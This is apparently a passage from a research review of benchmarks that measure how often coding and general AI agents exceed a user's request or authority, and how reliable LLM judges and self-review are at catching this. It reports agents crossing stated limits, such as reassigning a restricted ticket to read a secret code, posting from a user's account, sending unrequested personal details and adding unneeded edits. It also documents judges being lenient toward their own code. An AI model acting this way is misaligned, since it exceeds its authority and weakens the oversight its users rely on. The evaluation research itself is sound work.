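The differences in the full benchmark are too small to distinguish from chance. The researchers say that varying the other features diluted the effect, and that the 76 hand-picked scenarios give an upper bound on it. But varying other features doesn't by itself shrink an average difference, so stating the scope must have had a smaller effect in the new scenarios.

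For GLM-4.6, almost all of the change is in the "scope stated" column, where the share of runs in which the model overstepped rose from zero to nearly 12%. Without a stated scope, it overstepped about as often in both sets. The faulty race-condition rule may account for about two percentage points of the increase, since it can fire whatever the prompt says, but the rest has no clear explanation.

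Results on the small set also varied with the random seed. MiniMax-M2.7's rate without the paragraph was 21.1% with one seed and 6.6% with another. Stating the scope clearly helped in some scenarios, but neither 17.1 nor 2.6 points is a safe estimate of how much it helps with ordinary requests.

### Boundaries that nobody listed

Fixed rules require someone to foresee each violation. To catch the type guard in the `parse_date` patch, the scenario's writer would have had to guess that an agent might add one. A rule about which files the agent may edit wouldn't help, because the guard, the debug log and the renamed variable can all be in the same file as the fix.

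Qu and colleagues concede that their method works only where people can list the boundaries before the run and the logs record the agent's actions. An agent that changes something through a remote service may leave no trace that the rules can use. They suggest adding a language-model judge for such cases.

In SNARE, Qu and colleagues instead count a run as overeager if a trap fires or if the agent leaves behind any new file or removes any existing one. This rule can catch a deletion that nobody predicted, but the researchers acknowledge that it also flags additions and deletions the user would have accepted.

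Reported rates rose sharply for some agents. OpenHands running Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 1.1% in OverEager-Gen to 42.8% in SNARE. The new rule is one possible cause, but SNARE also steers its runs toward scenarios that have already triggered violations and adds pressure to the prompts, either of which could raise the rate. Fixed rules make the rates repeatable, but the rates differ too much between these two benchmarks from the same group to be a settled measure of overstepping.

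SNARE sometimes adds pressure by appending a sentence such as "Feel free to clean up anything else" to the user's request. Its rules are rigid, so the traps stay the same, and an agent that acts on that sentence can trigger one. A competent judge would at least consider whether the sentence had widened the scope of the request.

The catch-all rule would also miss most of the `parse_date` problem. It compares the lists of files before and after the run, so it would flag a reproduction script the agent left behind. It would not flag the type guard, the debug log or the renamed variable, because those edits only change a file that already existed.

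### A program first, then a judge

Caldwell and colleagues combine the two methods in ScopeBench, their security-testing benchmark. In each of the 30 tasks, the agent's goal is to recover a secret code that it can reach only by breaking the client's stated limits.

In one task, the agent has an ordinary account on a helpdesk website and must find out whether that account can read a restricted ticket. It may try to open the ticket, but it must not change who owns it. The attempt to open it fails, but the agent can then discover an internal address that lets it assign the ticket to itself and then read the code.

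A program first checks whether the agent submitted the right code. If it did, it must have crossed the boundary, assuming the task has no unintended permitted route. If it didn't, the program can't tell an agent that stopped at the boundary from one that reassigned the ticket and never wrote the code down. Claude Sonnet 5 therefore reads the remaining run records, with a list of what the client forbade. The final verdict is

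violation = M + (1 − M) × J

where M is 1 if the program found the code and J is 1 if the judge found a violation. The judge can add violations, but it can't overturn one that the program has proved.

Eight models completed 1,440 runs with stated limits:

| Result | Runs |
|---|---|
| Agent submitted the code | 227 |
| Judge found a violation, and the code appears in the run record | 46 |
| Judge found a violation, but the code does not appear | 285 |
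| No violation found | 882 |

A better program could have found the 46 runs in the second row by searching the records for the code. Finding the other 285 would have required rules for every forbidden machine, account and operation, including every alias and redirect an agent might use to reach them. If the judge's verdicts are sound, this is good evidence that fixed rules alone miss a great deal.

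Caldwell and colleagues checked the judge twice. They first used 100 runs that five annotators had labeled call by call. The judge caught all 74 runs that the majority considered violations, but it also flagged 9 of the other 26. Eight of those 9 had been flagged by at least one annotator, so most of the errors were on debatable cases. Kappa works out to 0.74. But the researchers had access to these runs while developing the judge, so the result may overstate the judge's accuracy.

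For the second check, one expert labeled 100 runs in which the agent hadn't submitted the code. The judge had flagged 50 of these runs and passed the other 50, but the expert didn't see its verdicts. The expert confirmed 36 of the flags and found no violations in the runs that the judge had passed.

If that 72% precision holds throughout, about 93 of the judge's 331 additional violations are false alarms, and the overall violation rate falls from 39% to about 32%. The judge may also have missed some violations, since finding no misses in 50 runs is compatible with up to about 50 among the 882 runs it passed. Even so, the judge probably found more violations than the program did.

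This is much stronger evidence than the near-zero kappas in SWE-Misbehavior, but the task is easier because violations were common, the client had stated the limits, and the judge had a detailed list of forbidden actions. A developer who reports a bug provides neither the limits nor the list. The program's check is also hard to apply to ordinary coding, where an agent can usually complete the task without overstepping, so completing it doesn't show that the agent overstepped.

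### The verdicts behind the 19.2% figure

*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study from Northeastern University, Carnegie Mellon University and the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill, also used a mixed design. The researchers ran four models in 24 configurations on 286 tasks. The agents exceeded their authority by taking a forbidden action in 1,315 of the 6,864 runs (19.2%). Only 32 of the tasks concern software development, and the rest range from travel bookings to health records.

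The researchers started from 44 documented cases in which an agent had overstepped, and varied them to create more tasks. Each task has a written list of actions that count as exceeding the user's authority. In one task, the user asks the agent to diagnose a compilation error and consult a forum, and the listed action is posting a reply from the user's account.

After the run, Claude Opus 5.5 uses the list and the run record to judge whether the agent did anything on the list. For tasks involving files or shell commands, fixed-rule checks first compare the final files with the originals and pass their findings to the judge. The judge makes the final decision, unlike in ScopeBench.

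The judge therefore only has to match actions against a list. Unlike a scope judge, it doesn't have to work out what the request permits. A human annotator who hadn't seen its verdicts agreed with 97 of 100. The sample deliberately included runs with both verdicts, so the rarity problem that undermined the 92.5% figure in SWE-Misbehavior is unlikely to explain this agreement.

Zhang and colleagues built temptation into the tasks, such as ambiguous instructions or a forbidden shortcut, and 118 of the 286 tasks contain malicious material that encourages the agent to overstep. The 19.2% is therefore not an estimate of how often agents overstep in everyday use. SNARE's overall rate of 19.5% is almost identical only by coincidence, since its tasks, agents and definition of a violation are all different.

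For these tasks, though, the true rate could be higher, because the researchers count only the listed actions. In one run, a user asked the AI agent to send a booking agent the dates of past performances. The list forbade sending the full export of the user's records, which included guest lists and access codes. The AI agent sent the dates, but added the venue, city and ticket tier, along with a short memo. The annotator considered this outside the user's request, while the judge found no match on the list. The judge was right about the list, but a scope judge would have to decide, as the annotator did, whether the additions were within the user's request.

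## Testing each block of a patch, and two judges who label the same blocks

Goel and colleagues undo each block the agent wrote and check whether the task's tests still pass. If the tests pass without it, the block is unneeded. This method can catch edits nobody predicted, such as the type guard in the `parse_date` patch, whereas a list of forbidden actions covers only what its writer foresaw.

Their November 2026 study covers 7,660 solved tasks, with 6,728 from SWE-bench Verified and 932 from DeepSWE, a benchmark of longer tasks in five programming languages. Eighteen models wrote the patches in GitHub Copilot CLI. The researchers graded human developers' patches the same way for comparison. They also had two language models label 80 of the blocks, which directly tests scope judges.

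### Undo a block and rerun the tests

For each patch, the researchers calculate

needed share = blocks whose removal makes a test fail / all blocks

In the `parse_date` patch, only the fix is needed, so the share is 1/4. SWE-bench resets the test files before grading, so undoing an agent's test edits can't change the result. The main figures therefore count only blocks of code.

Undoing blocks one at a time can mislabel them in two ways. If the renamed variable appeared in two blocks, undoing either would leave the code using an undefined name. The tests would fail and both blocks would count as needed, though nobody asked for the rename. If an agent fixed a bug in two places and either fix was enough, undoing either one alone would break nothing, and both would count as unneeded.

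Agents did slightly better than developers by this measure. Their average needed share on SWE-bench Verified was 88.7%, compared with 86.4% for developers. Eleven of the 18 models scored significantly higher than the developers, and three, all from Google's Gemini Flash series, scored significantly lower.

Goel and colleagues also traced each block to the step that wrote it. Steps spent exploring the code, reproducing the bug or trying out ideas produced only 154 of the 3,987 unneeded code blocks, while steps that wrote the fix produced 83%. The leftover debug log in the `parse_date` patch is therefore unusual, and a scope judge can't find most unneeded code just by looking for leftovers from debugging and experiments.

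### Why tests are an imperfect reference

By the same test, 33% of the developers' own code blocks are unneeded (434 of 1,317). Their needed share still averages 86.4% per patch, because that average counts every patch equally and half of the patches have a single code block. Undoing that block restores the original bug, so these patches score 100% automatically. They raise the average but add few blocks to the pooled count.

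Some of the 434 blocks may be surplus. Others handle inputs that no test covers, like the string of spaces in the earlier version of the `parse_date` request. To tell these cases apart, Goel and colleagues added behaviour checks modelled on PatchDiff. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) used this method in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* to find inputs on which two patches behave differently.

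For each block that the tests don't need, a model reads the issue and a diff that undoes the block. Without seeing the tests or the developer's patch, it writes a script that calls the affected code and prints the results. The researchers run this script on the agent's full patch, on the patch without the block, and on the developer's version. For the type guard, the script might pass a number to `parse_date` and print the resulting error.

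A block now also counts as needed if the developer's version behaves like the agent's full patch. The checks examined 3,559 of the agents' 3,987 unneeded blocks:

| Result of the behaviour check | Blocks | Share | New verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's version behaves like the full patch | 1,263 | 35.5% | Needed |
| Developer's version behaves like the patch without the block | 1,586 | 44.6% | Unneeded |
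| Some results match one, some the other | 133 | 3.7% | Unneeded |
| Developer's version matches neither | 169 | 4.7% | Unneeded |
| Undoing the block changes nothing the script can detect | 408 | 11.5% | Unneeded |

The checks seem good at detecting changes in behaviour. They found a change for all 112 blocks that were needed to pass the tests. The results depend somewhat on the model, though. When GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 checked the same 388 blocks, GPT-6.1 Sol found a change for 89% and Claude Opus 5.5 for 81%, with a kappa of 0.53 between them.

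Goel and colleagues call the 44.6% "unrequested" changes of behaviour, but the check compares the agent's code with the developer's code, not with the request. If the issue had asked for `None` on a string of spaces and the developer had forgotten it, an agent that implemented it would still be counted as making an unrequested change. Departure from the developer's code is a reasonable but imperfect stand-in for scope.

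People, too, often can't tell from a difference in behaviour whether a patch is correct. Wang and colleagues inspected 77 agent patches that passed the tests but behaved differently from the developer's. They had the issue, the tests and both patches, but still couldn't decide whether the agent's patch was correct in 51 cases. Three of the agent patches contained an irrelevant change, as did the developer's patch in two other cases.

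### Why the comparison with developers reverses

Agents do worse than developers under the stricter standard, which the researchers also use to grade models' reviews of their own patches. They come out ahead again under a third standard.

| A block is needed if undoing it… | Agents | Developers | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| makes a test fail | 88.7% | 86.4% | +2.3 |
| makes a test fail, or removes behaviour that the developer's version has | 92.5% | 97.0% | −4.5 |
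| makes a test fail, or changes any behaviour | 97.8% | 97.0% | +0.8 |

The developers' figure is the same in the last two rows because the middle standard compares their blocks with their own patch. If undoing a developer's block changes behaviour, the block matches the developer's patch because it is part of that patch. An agent's block has to match a patch that someone else wrote. The −4.5 points therefore show that agents add behaviour the developers didn't add, but not that developers keep to the request better.

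The same problem affects the headline improvement in the reference, from 33% of developer blocks unneeded to 3%. The final figure is low partly because developers are being graded against themselves. The two figures also use different averages. The drop is large with either method, from 33% to about 5% (71 of 1,317) when all blocks are pooled, and from 13.6% to 3.0% when the share is averaged over patches.

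People who labelled developers' changes by hand found more that didn't belong. In *A Fine-grained Data Set and Analysis of Tangling in Bug Fixing Commits*, Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues (2020) had four participants label every changed line in the fixes for 2,328 bugs in Java projects. They estimate that between 66% and 87% of the changes to production code were part of the fix. The rest included refactoring and unrelated improvements. Java lines aren't directly comparable with Python blocks, but these results suggest that 3% is too low an estimate of how often developers go beyond a bug report.

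*SWE-sweep* (2026), which tests whether agents can find bugs without being told about them, uses a model to screen developers' patches and reject those with "significant unrelated edits". Only changes in behaviour count as significant, so the screen would not reject a patch for an unrequested rename.

Goel and colleagues also compared the test results with where the developer had made changes. Of the agent blocks the tests marked as unneeded, 43% were outside every function the developer had changed, and the tests marked 62% of all agent blocks outside those functions. Patch size was a much worse guide. But location can't replace a person's judgement about the request, because a fix may need changes in a function the developer left alone, and an unrequested rename may be right beside the fix.

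### Two judges and 80 blocks

To get human judgements, the researchers prepared a packet of 80 code blocks. Twenty come from developers, 30 from the two models with the lowest share of needed blocks, and 30 from models with a high share. In each group, half of the blocks are needed according to the tests and half are unneeded.

Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra first labelled each block in the packet as *required*, *over-editing* or *unsure*, without knowing the test verdict or which model wrote the patch. They agreed on 72 of the 80 blocks, with a kappa of 0.63. The study's authors were supposed to approve or override these labels, but they left that stage to future work. The trial therefore shows how well the two judges agree with each other, but not yet how well either agrees with an engineer.

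The paper gives no count of how often each judge used each label, but the two published figures allow an estimate. Rearranging the formula for kappa gives

chance agreement = (0.90 − 0.63) / (1 − 0.63) ≈ 0.73

Suppose the judges used only two labels, and both gave the more common one to the same share q of blocks. Then

q² + (1 − q)² = 0.73

and q is about 0.84. Each judge would have given one label to about 67 blocks and the other to about 13.

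This is an inference from rounded figures, but it doesn't depend much on the assumptions. If the judges used the two labels at different rates, one could have given the rarer label to 11 blocks and the other to 15. If they also used *unsure*, and did so equally often, q would still be between 0.84 and 0.85.

The tests had put 40 of the packet's 80 blocks in each category. Unless the label was *unsure*, a judge that gave the same label to 67 blocks must have disagreed with the tests on at least 27 of them, or 34% of the packet, so its kappa against the tests could be no higher than about 0.33.

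Whether that is bad depends on which label was the common one. If it was *required*, the judges accepted at least 27 of the 40 blocks that the tests didn't need. This could be sensible, because the behaviour checks also count many such blocks as needed. At the study's overall rates, they would count about 19 of the 40 as needed and leave 21 unneeded, not far from the 13 that each judge would have flagged. If the common label was *over-editing*, the judges rejected at least 27 blocks without which the patch fails its tests, which would be a poor result. The first possibility seems much more likely, but the published figures can't confirm it.

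The judges agreed less often on the rarer label than they did overall (90%). If each used it 13 times and they disagreed on 8 blocks, they both gave it to 9 blocks, so when one judge used it, the other agreed only 69% of the time. The sample is also small, and a rough 95% confidence interval for the kappa runs from 0.39 to 0.87.

### Two judges can agree and both be wrong

Because there are only two possible labels, exactly one judge is right about each of the 8 disputed blocks. On each of the other 72, the judges are either both right or both wrong, so their average accuracy could be anywhere from 5% to 95%.

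Narrowing that range requires knowing how often the judges make the same mistake. For two judges with the same accuracy a, and a correlation r between their errors,

disagreement rate = 2a(1 − a)(1 − r)

If the two judges' errors are independent (r = 0), 10% disagreement implies that each judge is about 95% accurate, assuming both are better than chance. If r is 0.56, the same disagreement implies about 87% accuracy.

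The 0.56 comes from *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), which tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI on choosing the better of two answers. Each was 91% to 93% accurate, but they made the same errors 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Using models from different companies helped little, since their errors were about as correlated as those of three Google models. By the paper's formula, the three judges provided as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges would. Nobody has measured this correlation for scope labels, so the 87% is only an illustration.

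Larger panels have the same weakness. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026), all 32 models contradicted the human label on 38, 8 and 4 items in three sets of language-reasoning questions. If the models' errors were independent, we would expect fewer than one such item. Some of these items may be hard, so the result doesn't prove that the models share a particular flaw.

Several studies find that judges agree with one another more than with people. In *M-GATE* (2026), a translation benchmark, the average correlation between pairs of judges was 0.83, compared with about 0.65 between a judge and a human. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports the same pattern for judges that score work against written criteria. Judges can still be useful. In *M-GATE*, the average score of three judges had a correlation of 0.78 with the average score of three people, at least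 as high as the agreement between individual people. The researchers needed human scores to establish this.

Another problem with the 80-block trial is that both judges are among the 18 models whose patches the study grades. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), judges overrate weaker models because they mark a wrong answer as correct when they would have given it themselves. Some also overrate models from their own company. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) similarly found that judges favour models whose mistakes resemble their own. By analogy, a judge that would have added the type guard itself might well label it required.

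Each group in the packet contains as many needed blocks as unneeded ones, so a judge that simply favoured its own company's code would agree with the tests no more often than chance. Its labels would still be a bad basis for ranking the models. The two models with the lowest share of needed blocks are both Gemini models, and those with the highest are Claude and GPT models, the same families as the judges. Hiding the model's name helps only if the judge can't recognize the model's style.

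### How suggested labels influence annotators

Under the protocol, each author approves or overrides the judges' label where the judges agree, and labels the block directly where the judges disagree. The authors would therefore start from a suggestion for 72 of the 80 blocks. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that this may anchor the authors' answers, pulling them towards the suggested labels.

Experiments suggest the pull can be very strong. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, asked 410 people to label themes in recorded community conversations. Without suggestions, the majority of annotators chose only 40% of the labels that GPT-4 had chosen. When other annotators saw GPT-4's labels first, the figure rose to between 81% and 87%, depending on how the screen presented them. This made GPT-4 appear far more accurate. Its F1 score, which combines precision and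 recall, rose from 0.47 against the unassisted labels to 0.79 against the assisted ones, though its answers hadn't changed.

These were crowdworkers doing a subjective task. Software engineers may be harder to sway, but judging the type guard is also subjective, and the effect would probably be strongest on blocks like it.

The protocol also asks for a reason whenever an author overrides a label, so approving it is easier. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested a similar burden in a randomized experiment with 2,784 people, who checked emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Those who had to supply the right figure whenever they rejected one made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong figures. Their overall accuracy didn't fall, because they also rejected fewer correct figures. In a scope trial, the same reluctance to override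 labels would still inflate the judges' measured agreement with people.

Anchoring would also weaken the protocol's safeguard, which is a plan to expand the packet to 200 blocks if the kappa between authors is below 0.6. Authors who see the same suggestions will tend to agree because of them. In the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues, 8% of GPT-4's labels were chosen by all five annotators when they worked unaided, and 38% when the screen already highlighted those labels.

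Goel and colleagues intend to publish the judges' raw labels, the final human labels and the override rate separately. These would show how often they changed a judge's label, but not how often they would have chosen a different one without seeing the judge's first. Other researchers avoid this problem by collecting human labels first. Annotators for *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a study of what texts reveal about their speakers, gave their own answers before seeing the model's. The auditor for *MIRROR* (2026), a benchmark of how accurately models assess their own abilities, labelled items with the automated scores hidden and reconciled disagreements afterwards.

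A judge's measured agreement with people also depends on who the annotators are. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared one judge's scores for 1,600 summaries with those of two groups of people. The correlation was between 0.43 and 0.61 with three experts, but only between 0.03 and 0.07 with five crowdworkers. For the 80 blocks, the annotators would be the researchers behind the over-editing study, who have thought about unneeded code far more than most people who file bug reports. Even careful outsiders disagree about what belongs to a fix. In the Java study by Herbold and colleagues, fewer than three of the four participants agreed on 14.3% of the changed production lines. With only 80 blocks, it would take little work to have several engineers from outside the study label them without suggestions, and ideally to ask the people who wrote the issues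 as well.

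## Asking a model to review its own edits

In another experiment, Goel and colleagues used a judge as close as possible to the agent itself. They showed each model an issue and the patch it had written, then asked it to justify every edit and drop any it couldn't justify. This shows how well a scope judge does when it understands the request no better than the agent did.

The experiment covered 6,345 patches by 17 models, containing 13,729 blocks of code. Three of the models were no longer available, so sibling models reviewed their patches instead. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed the patches of Claude Opus 5. The reviewers had no tools, so they couldn't run the code.

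The main reference labels come from the tests and behaviour checks described in the previous section.

| | Unneeded | Needed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped | 813 | 425 | 1,238 |
| Kept | 1,478 | 11,013 | 12,491 |
| Total | 2,291 | 11,438 | 13,729 |

The models dropped 1,238 of their own blocks, and 813 of those were unneeded, so precision is 65.7%. There were 2,291 unneeded blocks in total, so recall is 35.5%. The reviewers agreed with the reference on 86.1% of blocks, but a reviewer that kept everything would have agreed on 83.3%, so kappa is only 0.39.

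The prompt that Goel and colleagues adapted tells the model to "Remove every hunk you cannot justify", where a hunk is roughly a block of changed lines. This instruction may explain some of the low recall, because a language model can nearly always write one line in defence of an edit. For example, it could justify the type guard in the `parse_date` patch with "prevents a crash on unexpected input".

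### What the reviewers dropped

The researchers also scored the same 1,238 drops against other definitions of "unneeded".

| A block is unneeded if undoing it… | Unneeded blocks | Correct drops | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| breaks no test | 3,375 (24.6%) | 972 | 78.5% | 28.8% |
| breaks no test and removes no behaviour that the developer's version has | 2,291 (16.7%) | 813 | 65.7% | 35.5% |
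| breaks no test and causes no detected change in behaviour | 707 (5.1%) | 203 | 16.4% | 28.7% |

The reviewers' answers are the same in every row. Precision falls from 0.785 to 0.164 because fewer blocks count as unneeded, so a precision figure for self-review means little without the definition of "unneeded" it uses. Precision varies less relative to the share of all blocks that are unneeded. Under each definition, a dropped block was between three and four times as likely to be unneeded as an average block.

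The last definition is a poor fit for judging scope because it counts a block as needed if it changes any behaviour, including behaviour nobody asked for. But together the three rows show that the reviewers dropped 266 blocks that were needed to pass the tests and another 159 that added untested behaviour also found in the developer's version. The largest group, 610 blocks, changed behaviour in ways that didn't fully match the developer's version. The remaining 203 caused no detected change, although the behaviour checks couldn't examine some of them.

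The reviewers were also selective among blocks that no test needed. They dropped 40.5% of those where the developer's version behaves like the patch without the block, but only 14.7% of those where it behaves like the full patch. They were not shown the tests or the developer's patch, so their choices seem to reflect something about what the issue called for. They may also have memorized the developers' fixes, which are public. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have seen SWE-bench Verified in training.

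Some of the 266 drops that look plainly wrong may be right. When a rename spans two blocks, the reference counts both as needed, but a reviewer can drop both together without harm. The drops broke 1.8% of patches, or about 114 if the percentage is of all 6,345. Either the wrong drops were concentrated in a few patches, or some were harmless when made together.

### Pruning with tests instead

Goel and colleagues compared self-review with a program that undoes a block whenever the agent's own tests and the project's existing tests still pass without it. They also looked at the blocks both methods would drop.

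| | Self-review | Pruning by tests | Dropped by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patches covered | 6,345 | 2,495 | 2,344 |
| Blocks dropped | 1,238 | 863 | 229 |
| Precision | 65.7% | 46.3% | 67.7% |
| Recall | 35.5% | 67.3% | 27.1% |
| Patches that still pass | 98.2% | 89.1% | 98.3% |

Pruning finds nearly twice the share of unneeded code, but it breaks about one patch in nine. Most of the blocks it wrongly drops have behaviour that neither set of tests covers. It also works on fewer patches, because most run records contain no test command that the program can reuse.

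The last column suggests that the reviewers provide information that the tests don't. Requiring a reviewer's agreement raises the precision of pruning by 21 percentage points, while requiring agreement from the tests raises the precision of self-review by only two. These differences are approximate because the columns cover different patches.

### Correcting a rate for the judge's errors

The self-reviewers flagged 9.0% of blocks, while the main reference counts 16.7% as unneeded. Anyone who published the reviewers' figure as the rate of unneeded code would be reporting little more than half the true rate. The gap follows from the formula used earlier for SWE-Misbehavior. With a false-alarm rate of 425/11,438, or 3.7%, the expected flagged rate is

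0.167 × 0.355 + 0.833 × 0.037 = 0.090

The rearranged formula, known as the Rogan–Gladen estimator, recovers the true rate. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets it out for language-model judges. Here it gives

(0.090 − 0.037) / (0.355 − 0.037) = 0.167

The answer is exact here only because the error rates come from the same blocks. The correction is useful for patches that nobody has graded, but then the error rates have to come from other data, and small mistakes in them change the result a great deal. If 9.0% of the new patches were flagged, a false-alarm rate of 2% would imply a true rate of 21%, while a false-alarm rate of 5% would imply 13%.

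*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) points out that the judge's recall must also exceed its false-alarm rate. If the two are equal, the judge flags needed and unneeded blocks equally often, and the formula divides by zero. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the result becomes unstable when the difference is small. For self-review the difference is 0.32, so an error of one percentage point in the flagged rate becomes an error of about three points in the corrected rate.

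The corrected rate is negative when the flagged rate is below the false-alarm rate, as it was for GPT-5 in smolagents. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which applies the same correction to reviews of scientific papers, sets negative results to zero.

*Catching One in Five* (2026) cautions against combining a recall measured on one unit with a flagged rate measured on another. For example, recall per block can't be used to correct the share of patches flagged as containing an unrequested edit. It also notes that a flagged rate near zero from a judge with low recall gives almost no information about the true rate.

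The formula also cannot correct for a poor reference. Applied to the same 9.0% with the error rates for each of the three definitions above, it gives 24.6%, 16.7% and 5.1%. All three are rates of unneeded code, and no correction turns them into a rate of unrequested edits.

Correcting the published rate for the judge's errors is safest when the judge's recall is well above its false-alarm rate and people have labelled a random sample of the same agent's edits. The sample should be large enough to measure recall, and its labels should use the same unit and definition as the published rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* adds a confidence interval to the corrected rate, which is worth reporting because labelled samples are usually small.

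### Favouring one's own code or repeating one's own reading

Reusing error rates measured elsewhere is especially risky if a judge treats its own code differently from other models' code. The 35.5% recall would then apply only to self-review, and using the same figures to correct several agents' rates would distort the comparison between those agents.

Being the author could have caused the 1,478 misses in at least two ways. A model might favour code because it wrote it, or it might read the request the same way twice. For example, a model that took the `parse_date` report to call for a type guard will probably find the guard justified on a second look, even if it doesn't favour its own code. Authorship may also not matter, and these blocks may be hard for any judge.

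Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, tested whether models favour their own patches by changing only where the patch appeared in the conversation. They measured how often a model rated a patch that passed its tests above one that failed, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The score was 0.99 when the model saw its patch as new material from the user, 0.92 when the patch appeared in the model's own previous turn, and 0.89 when the model wrote and rated the patch in a single response. Simply telling a model that it had written a patch made little difference.

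Goel and colleagues ran their reviews on stored patches, probably in fresh conversations, so this effect is unlikely to explain many of the misses. But an agent that reviews its patch at the end of the session in which it wrote it may find less than 35.5% of the unneeded code.

Some models are lenient towards their own code even in a fresh context. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, had ten models review finished code without telling them who wrote it. For each author, the reviewers saw 109 wrong and 109 correct implementations of the same requests.

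| Reviewer | Own wrong code accepted | Others' wrong code accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Three GPT models | 68–82% | 37–52% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91% | 75% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 94% | 88% |
| GLM-5.3 | 98% | 94% |

The other four reviewers showed no clear difference. The GPT models also rejected less of their own correct code (14–34%) than of other models' correct code (45–61%), so they were more lenient towards their own work whether it was right or wrong.

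Both explanations predict this pattern. A model that favours its own code will accept more of it, and so will a model that checks code against its own reading of the specification, whether or not that reading matches the hidden tests.

Either way, the leniency can badly distort a comparison of agents. Suppose two agents each get 20% of their implementations wrong, and one of them, a GPT model, reviews both. With error rates in the middle of the ranges above, it would reject about 24% of its own implementations and more than half of the other agent's. Correcting these figures for the reviewer's error rates wouldn't help much, because GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 rejected wrong code only about one percentage point more often than correct code. The correction divides by that difference, so it would magnify any error about a hundredfold.

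Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, found the same tendency with yes-or-no criteria. Each criterion was a unit test, and the judge predicted whether the code would pass it. When code failed a test, GPT-5 wrongly predicted a pass about 20 times as often for its own code as for code from unrelated models. The ratio was between 1.7 and 1.8 for two Claude models and close to 1 for several others. GPT-5 was right on 97% of all verdicts, so these mistakes were rare.

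A strong model tends to fail on hard items, where any judge might go wrong. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested whether this explains judges' apparent preference for their own answers. They replaced a judge's own wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question, and the judges often preferred the replacement too. On average, the judges' difficulty with the questions accounted for 89.6% of what earlier methods had measured as self-preference.

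Most of the judges in that study were older and smaller than today's coding agents, and they chose between two answers instead of labelling edits one at a time. Even so, studies of code badly need its control. The author models in Cuadron and Gupta's experiment failed on partly different requests, so difficulty may explain some of the gap there too. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) surveys the dispute and concludes that measurement problems may account for most reported self-preference, though the cause of the rest is still contested.

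### Whether a different model would catch more

An outside reviewer helps if it is good at the task. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had two models write and review solutions to 116 programming problems without running the code.

| Writer | Pass rate, no review | After self-review | After review by the other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 84.5% | 89.7% |
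| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |

Codex's review of its own work produced about 70% as much improvement as Claude's review did. When Codex reviewed Claude's solutions, it fixed 3 and broke 13. The simplest explanation is that the model that was better at programming was also better at reviewing, and that using a reviewer from another company was no advantage in itself.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) also makes it hard to separate the effect of a reviewer's ability from that of its independence. Reviewers looked for 150 errors planted in code, tutorials and presentation scripts. A leading outside model did not score significantly better than a fresh session of the model that had written the material. The two models found partly different errors, and one review by each found 56.7% of the planted errors, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by the writer. But two reviews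 by the outside model did not do significantly worse than one by each, so the outside model's ability may explain the gain.

Planted errors also leave out the case that matters most for scope, in which a model misreads the request and then repeats the misreading when it reviews its edits. The writing model didn't make the planted errors, so they can't show whether it would do this. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, had 37 models check answers that models had actually given to reasoning, mathematics and knowledge questions. Checking across model families helped most and self-checking least, and the benefit shrank as the two models' answers became more alike. If this also holds for code, the sibling reviewers in the over-editing study were barely independent of the model that wrote the edits.

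A reviewer that catches more errors may also raise more false alarms. In Cuadron and Gupta's experiment, the GPT models rejected a far larger share of wrong code when it came from other authors than when it was their own. The share of correct code they rejected rose by nearly as much, so they were stricter with other authors' code but not much better at telling whether it was correct.

The 80-block trial allows a rough comparison with outside judges. If the estimate in the previous section is right, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each labelled about 13 blocks as over-editing. No test needed 40 of the blocks, so even if all those labels were correct, each judge found at most about a third of the 40. The self-reviewers found 28.8% by the same standard. The prompts and samples differed, and the packet may have included some of the judges' own code, but the trial gives no sign that outside judges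 would find much more than self-reviewers.

The self-review experiment can't show whether models favour their own edits, because no unrelated model reviewed the same patches. The reviewers kept 91.0% of blocks, while 83.3% were needed according to the reference. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) calls this kind of difference a bias coefficient and calculates it separately for each author whose code a judge assesses. Here it is about +0.08, which means the reviewers were lenient. The experiment also lacks the same reviewers' coefficients on other models' code, which would show whether they are as lenient towards code they didn't write.

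A suitable control would give each patch to the model that wrote it and to an unrelated model of similar ability, with the same prompt and a fresh context. Both would judge the same blocks, so difficulty would affect them equally. If the unrelated model found more unneeded blocks without wrongly flagging more needed ones, then having written the patch would be part of the reason the first model missed them.

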